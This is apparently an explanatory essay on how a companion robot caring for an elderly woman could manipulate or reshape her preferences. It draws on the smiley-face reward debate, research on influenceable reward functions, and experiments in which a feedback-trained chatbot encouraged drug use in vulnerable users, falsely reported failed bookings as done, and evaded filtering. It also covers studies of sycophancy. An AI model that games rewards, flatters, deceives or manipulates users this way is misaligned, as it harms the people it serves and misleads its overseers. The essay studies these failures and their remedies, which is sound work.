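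Consent also has to last until the touch ends. Block and colleagues describe an earlier hugging robot that couldn't detect when to release people who hugged it without making contact. One person was trapped until an experimenter freed them. HuggieBot normally opens its arms when the person lets go or leans back. Its arms are also weak enough for people to overpower, and it has an emergency stop. But these safeguards work best for someone who can move freely. If Mara were too frail to push and her hands were resting on the robot's back, she would need to be able to end the hug by saying "stop", but HuggieBot's release signals don't include speech.

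## How acting on the model can change or exploit the person

Permission limits what the robot may do to Mara, but not how it may get her to say yes. When the robot acts on its estimate of her feelings, it also affects the evidence it uses to make that estimate. It can get her to show enjoyment she doesn't feel, for example by smiling, or it can change what she wants so that she becomes easier to please.

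### Smiling faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed building machines that value human happiness. He distrusted fixed laws of robot behaviour because laws are ambiguous and a very intelligent machine could look for loopholes in them. He proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more intelligent machines as their values. He warned against reducing human happiness to a single number, such as an average, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people.

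Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, criticised the proposal in a draft book chapter in 2006. He asked whether a network trained to recognise smiling faces would also count a tiny picture of a smiley as one. If so, a superintelligent machine whose goal was to produce smiling faces might fill the galaxy with microscopic smileys. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, answered that this required the machine to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley from a human face. He said even simple networks could learn the difference.

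Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, replied that the machine might distinguish human smiles from molecular smileys and still classify both as smiles. If its training data contains smiles, frowns, cats and boats, those examples fit both a concept of "smile" that excludes molecular smileys and one that includes them. Which concept the machine adopts depends on how it generalises, not on how intelligent it is. He added that even a machine with exactly the right concept of a human smile would be dangerous. It would seem to work while pleasing people was the only way it could get smiles, but once it had the power, it could fix people's faces in a permanent smile.

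Hibbard was right that a capable machine could tell the two apart, but Yudkowsky's second objection doesn't depend on the machine confusing faces. If the reward function counts smiles, understanding happiness better gives the machine no reason to pursue it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) repeats the point that reducing happiness to a number of smileys is hardly a sign of intelligence. That criticism applies to whoever chose the goal, but the machine could still be intelligent in how it pursues that goal. Hibbard later conceded in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that his original proposal might lead AI systems to alter people so that they expressed more happiness.

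### The robot behind the door

A household robot can't rewire anyone's face, but it can find cheap ways to get smiles. In an earlier example, a smile raised the probability that Mara had enjoyed a hug to 80 percent, and the lack of one lowered it to 46 percent. Suppose the robot applies these figures to everything it does. It then discovers that if it pops out from behind a door, she gives a startled laugh 60 percent of the time, which its camera records as a smile. Its estimate of how often she enjoys this is

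0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.46 = 0.66

Even if she actually enjoys it one time in ten, the robot will prefer it to a hug, and will start hiding behind doors.

The figures were right for hugs but became wrong because the robot searched for whatever produced smiles, which led it to actions for which a smile was not a reliable sign of enjoyment. The robot that took a woman's stare as a sign of comfort misread a reaction she would have had anyway, whereas this robot's search leads it to cause reactions that it will misread. The designers would have to ask Mara how she felt about being startled, and ask again whenever the robot found a new action that was unusually good at making her smile.

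Flattery is harder to detect because she may really enjoy it. If the robot praises her cardigan, it does little harm. But if she asks whether she is steady enough to take the stairs alone, "You're doing wonderfully" will probably make her smile more than "Not yet", and she could fall if she believes it.

### When the robot changes what she wants

The second failure can occur even if the robot measures her feelings perfectly. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that most alignment methods assume a person has one fixed reward function. They replace it with a family of functions R_θ, where θ stands for everything about her that affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change θ as well as the world:

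T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that taking action a in situation s, with a person in state θ, leads to situation s′ and state θ′. The system *influences* her if θ develops differently than it would have had the system done nothing.

Suppose the robot greets Mara on two days. At first she values a hug at −2 and a nod at 1. Repeated touch often becomes less pleasant, but suppose that here a single hug gets her used to the robot, and from then on she values a hug at 5 and a nod still at 1. The robot can score each plan by her initial preferences, by those she has at the time of each greeting, or by those she ends up with:

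| Plan | Initial | At the time | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nod, then nod | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Nod, then hug | −1 | −1 | 6 |
| Hug, then nod | −1 | −1 | 6 |
| Hug, then hug | −4 | 3 | 10 |

If each action is scored by her preferences when it happens, two hugs score −2 + 5 = 3, which beats two nods. The robot therefore gives her a hug she dislikes so that she will come to like hugs. Over 30 days, hugging scores 143 and nodding 30. Even if she came to value hugs at only 2, hugging would score higher than nodding in any plan longer than four days. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, in a simple class of cases, a system that plans far enough ahead will always change a person's preferences if doing so allows a higher average reward than it could get without changing them.

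Planning only one day ahead would remove the incentive in this example, because the first hug scores −2 and a nod scores 1. But in Carroll and colleagues' example, a system that ignores the future will always choose clickbait, because clickbait gets a reader's attention today and she loses trust in the site only later.

#### Whose judgement should count

Judging by Mara's initial preferences protects her from the unwanted hug, but it also ignores any later change in what she wants. If a year of visits from her grandchildren made her fond of hugs, the robot would still nod instead of hugging her. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns a man's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and keeps encouraging those patterns after he would have begun to question them. They call this *reward lock-in*. Relying on initial preferences can even lead a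 system to change someone for the worse. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that served this ambition would push him to become a poet and to remain one.

Judging each moment by the preferences she has then respects what she feels at the time, but it gives the robot a reason to change those preferences, as in the example. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems that learn from engagement work this way, and so does TAMER, the method that divides credit for feedback among recent actions.

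Judging by Mara's final preferences has the benefit of hindsight, since people often understand an experience better afterwards. But it ignores everything she wanted before the change. In the example, even a robot that planned for a single day would hug her, because she values the hug at 5 once it has happened. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles this, because people judge an answer after reading it. A model can therefore get a higher rating by persuading them that the answer was good.

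Hibbard's own fix was to have people as they are now judge possible futures, so that the machine gains nothing by making them easier to please. He also thought it would be a catastrophe if machines kept serving people's old values after those values changed, so his design relearns them at regular intervals. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this is enough. For example, if Mara has stopped objecting to hugs because objecting never worked, the machine will record at its next update that she accepts them.

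A comparison of eight ways of judging an AI's behavior found that each one either rewards influence people might not want or is too cautious to be of much use.

### How a chatbot learned to pick its victims

Training can lead a system to exploit people through trial and error, even if the system has no plan to do so. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. Some users asked for support in harmful habits, and others asked the model to book tickets with a tool that then failed. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use and telling users that failed bookings had gone through.

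In those tests, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then made the therapy conversations more realistic by having only some users reward it, and gave those users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A test on 100 random users would have a 13 percent chance of including none of the vulnerable ones. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original.

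The users were language models following the researchers' instructions, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such advice. Its main lesson is that a model with information about its user can learn tricks that work on that particular person. Training on paid raters' judgements can only teach tricks that work on people in general, because the model usually has no information about who the rater is. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for systems with a separate model for each user, which is what the designers of Mara's robot would like to build.

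### Flattery from systems that know the user

More recent experiments have tested whether information about a user makes language models agree with them too readily. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending it an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without information about the student. Another language model checked each reply for any acknowledgement that the person asking had done something wrong.

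A short memory profile of the student increased flattering agreement by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, so personal information doesn't always make a model more flattering. Some models also became more agreeable after synthetic conversations unrelated to the student.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, wrote 3,298 messages from fictional users and tested 14 models. Because users are sometimes right, they counted agreement as inappropriate only when a claim called for correction or doubt. Putting a profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A conversation with a different fictional user also raised it, while a long analytical text slightly lowered it. Part of the effect therefore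 seems to come from the social setting rather than from knowledge of the user.

They also checked whether people reward flattery when comparing answers, and found only a weak tendency. In votes from the website Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 28.4 percent of comparisons and less agreeable in 19.8 percent, with the rest tied. In Community Alignment, the figures were 15.8 and 14.3 percent. For false claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters leaned towards agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against it. How designers collect judgements may therefore matter as much as what people like. A weak average tendency is only partly reassuring, because Williams and colleagues' model needed just a few users who rewarded it.

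People want a companion robot to be warm, which creates a further problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim and others in which training language models to be warm made them less accurate and more sycophantic. Jain and colleagues describe a man who became convinced, over a 300-hour conversation with ChatGPT, that he had discovered a new mathematical formula. Few human friends would have listened for that long, but we can't tell from one case how much the chatbot contributed.

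*OP-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants with memory, checks whether an assistant will confirm a memory that isn't in its records. This kind of flattery matters especially for people with dementia. If Mara said, "You always hug me in the morning," an agreeable robot might say yes and treat the false memory as permission to hug her. None of these experiments involved touch, and a robot that flatters people by how it holds them may need different tests.

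### What might prevent it

Designers could penalise the robot for changing Mara's preferences. In the two-day example, a penalty of more than 1 would make nodding the better plan. Over 30 days, the penalty would have to exceed 113, because the robot has more time to benefit from the change. Calculating the penalty would also require knowing how her preferences would have developed without the robot, which no one can observe.

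A stricter rule forbids any influence, but in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples it allows only inaction. They propose a rule that permits influence if every version of the person would prefer the plan to inaction. If doing nothing scores 0, nodding passes because it scores 2 by both her old and her new preferences. Hugging her twice fails because it scores −4 by the old ones. The rule works well here, but it too may allow only inaction when a person's possible selves disagree more.

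A person or model other than the user could judge the AI's behaviour. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but no version worked reliably. In the booking task, the filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned instead to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning the weather. Adding ordinary safety data helped even less. When this data made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations largely remained. The model still did better on the standard tests, which made it look safer than it was.

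The robot could also wait before asking Mara for her judgement. By the next day, she would know whether the ticket existed, or whether she was still annoyed about the door. But waiting also gives the robot more time to change her. Delay is therefore safest when the judgement depends on facts that will come to light, and riskier when it depends on tastes the robot has been shaping. Williams and colleagues did not test delayed judgements or real users.

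The robot could also store less about Mara. It needs a record of how firmly she likes her hand held, but it may not need a note that she is lonely on Sundays. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that leaving out a memory profile would reduce flattery in some models. Deleting sensitive labels is a weaker protection. Williams and colleagues' model still learned to target susceptible users without a label marking them as gullible, because it could use other differences between users. However, if the robot doesn't keep a record that Mara dislikes hugs, it may hug her again.

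#### Letting her read and correct the model

The robot could tell Mara what it believes about her and why: "You probably like hugs, because you smiled after three of them." If she replied that she was being polite, the robot would consider it less likely that she likes hugs and stop treating those smiles as evidence. Her reply would correct the false assumption that she smiled because she enjoyed the hugs, which observing more smiles would not do. Hibbard likewise argues that systems that model people so closely need openness and consent.

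For this to work, the page she reads has to describe what actually determines the robot's actions. A method such as variational preference learning represents her as a list of numbers she can't interpret, so something has to translate them into sentences. The robot's own explanation may not be reliable. When Williams and colleagues had their models reason in writing before answering, the reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. A safer design would store her preferences as plain statements and allow the robot to use only those, although the robot would probably predict her reactions less well.

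Mara would also have to use the page. Participants in Jain and colleagues' experiment could delete any exchange they didn't want the researchers to have, but only six people did, removing 14 queries between them. The others may have had little to hide, and deleting a query is different from correcting a belief. Still, designers shouldn't assume that a mistake is harmless because Mara could have fixed it. The robot could raise its most consequential beliefs itself, such as that she no longer minds being lifted, and wait for her to confirm them. It should phrase them as questions, because someone who is told often enough that she likes hugs may come to believe it.

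### When change is welcome

A robot that never changed Mara would be a poor companion. Carroll and colleagues point out that people use tutors and therapy chatbots because they want to change. Suppose that for a month the robot has let go every time Mara leaned back. She now trusts its arms and enjoys a hug that would have frightened her on the first day. The numbers in the two-day example could equally describe her or someone who was lonely and gave in. Carroll and colleagues show that the same mathematics can fit both influence that seems sinister and influence that seems desirable, so no formula that uses only those numbers can tell the two apart.

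The difference lies partly in how the change came about. If the robot starts dropping cups, trust that grew from its reliability should shrink, but trust that came from its compliments may not. It also matters whether the robot could have told her what it was doing without spoiling the effect. Moving slowly so that she can see it always lets go works just as well if the robot tells her why, whereas hugging her on Sundays because she is too lonely to refuse does not.

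It also matters whether the person wanted to change. Carroll and colleagues note that their model cannot directly express this, because its reward functions evaluate actions and situations, not changes in preferences. Suppose Mara, who hates being lifted, asks the robot to help her get used to it so that she can sit by the window. It might begin with lifts of a few seconds and stop whenever she says so. She would dislike the first lifts but still want the robot to continue. If it had instead lifted her every day without asking until she stopped minding, she might have ended up with the same preferences, but the robot would have overruled her. The robot could also have talked her into asking, so the designers should keep a record of what it said to her beforehand and let her, or someone she trusts, read it.
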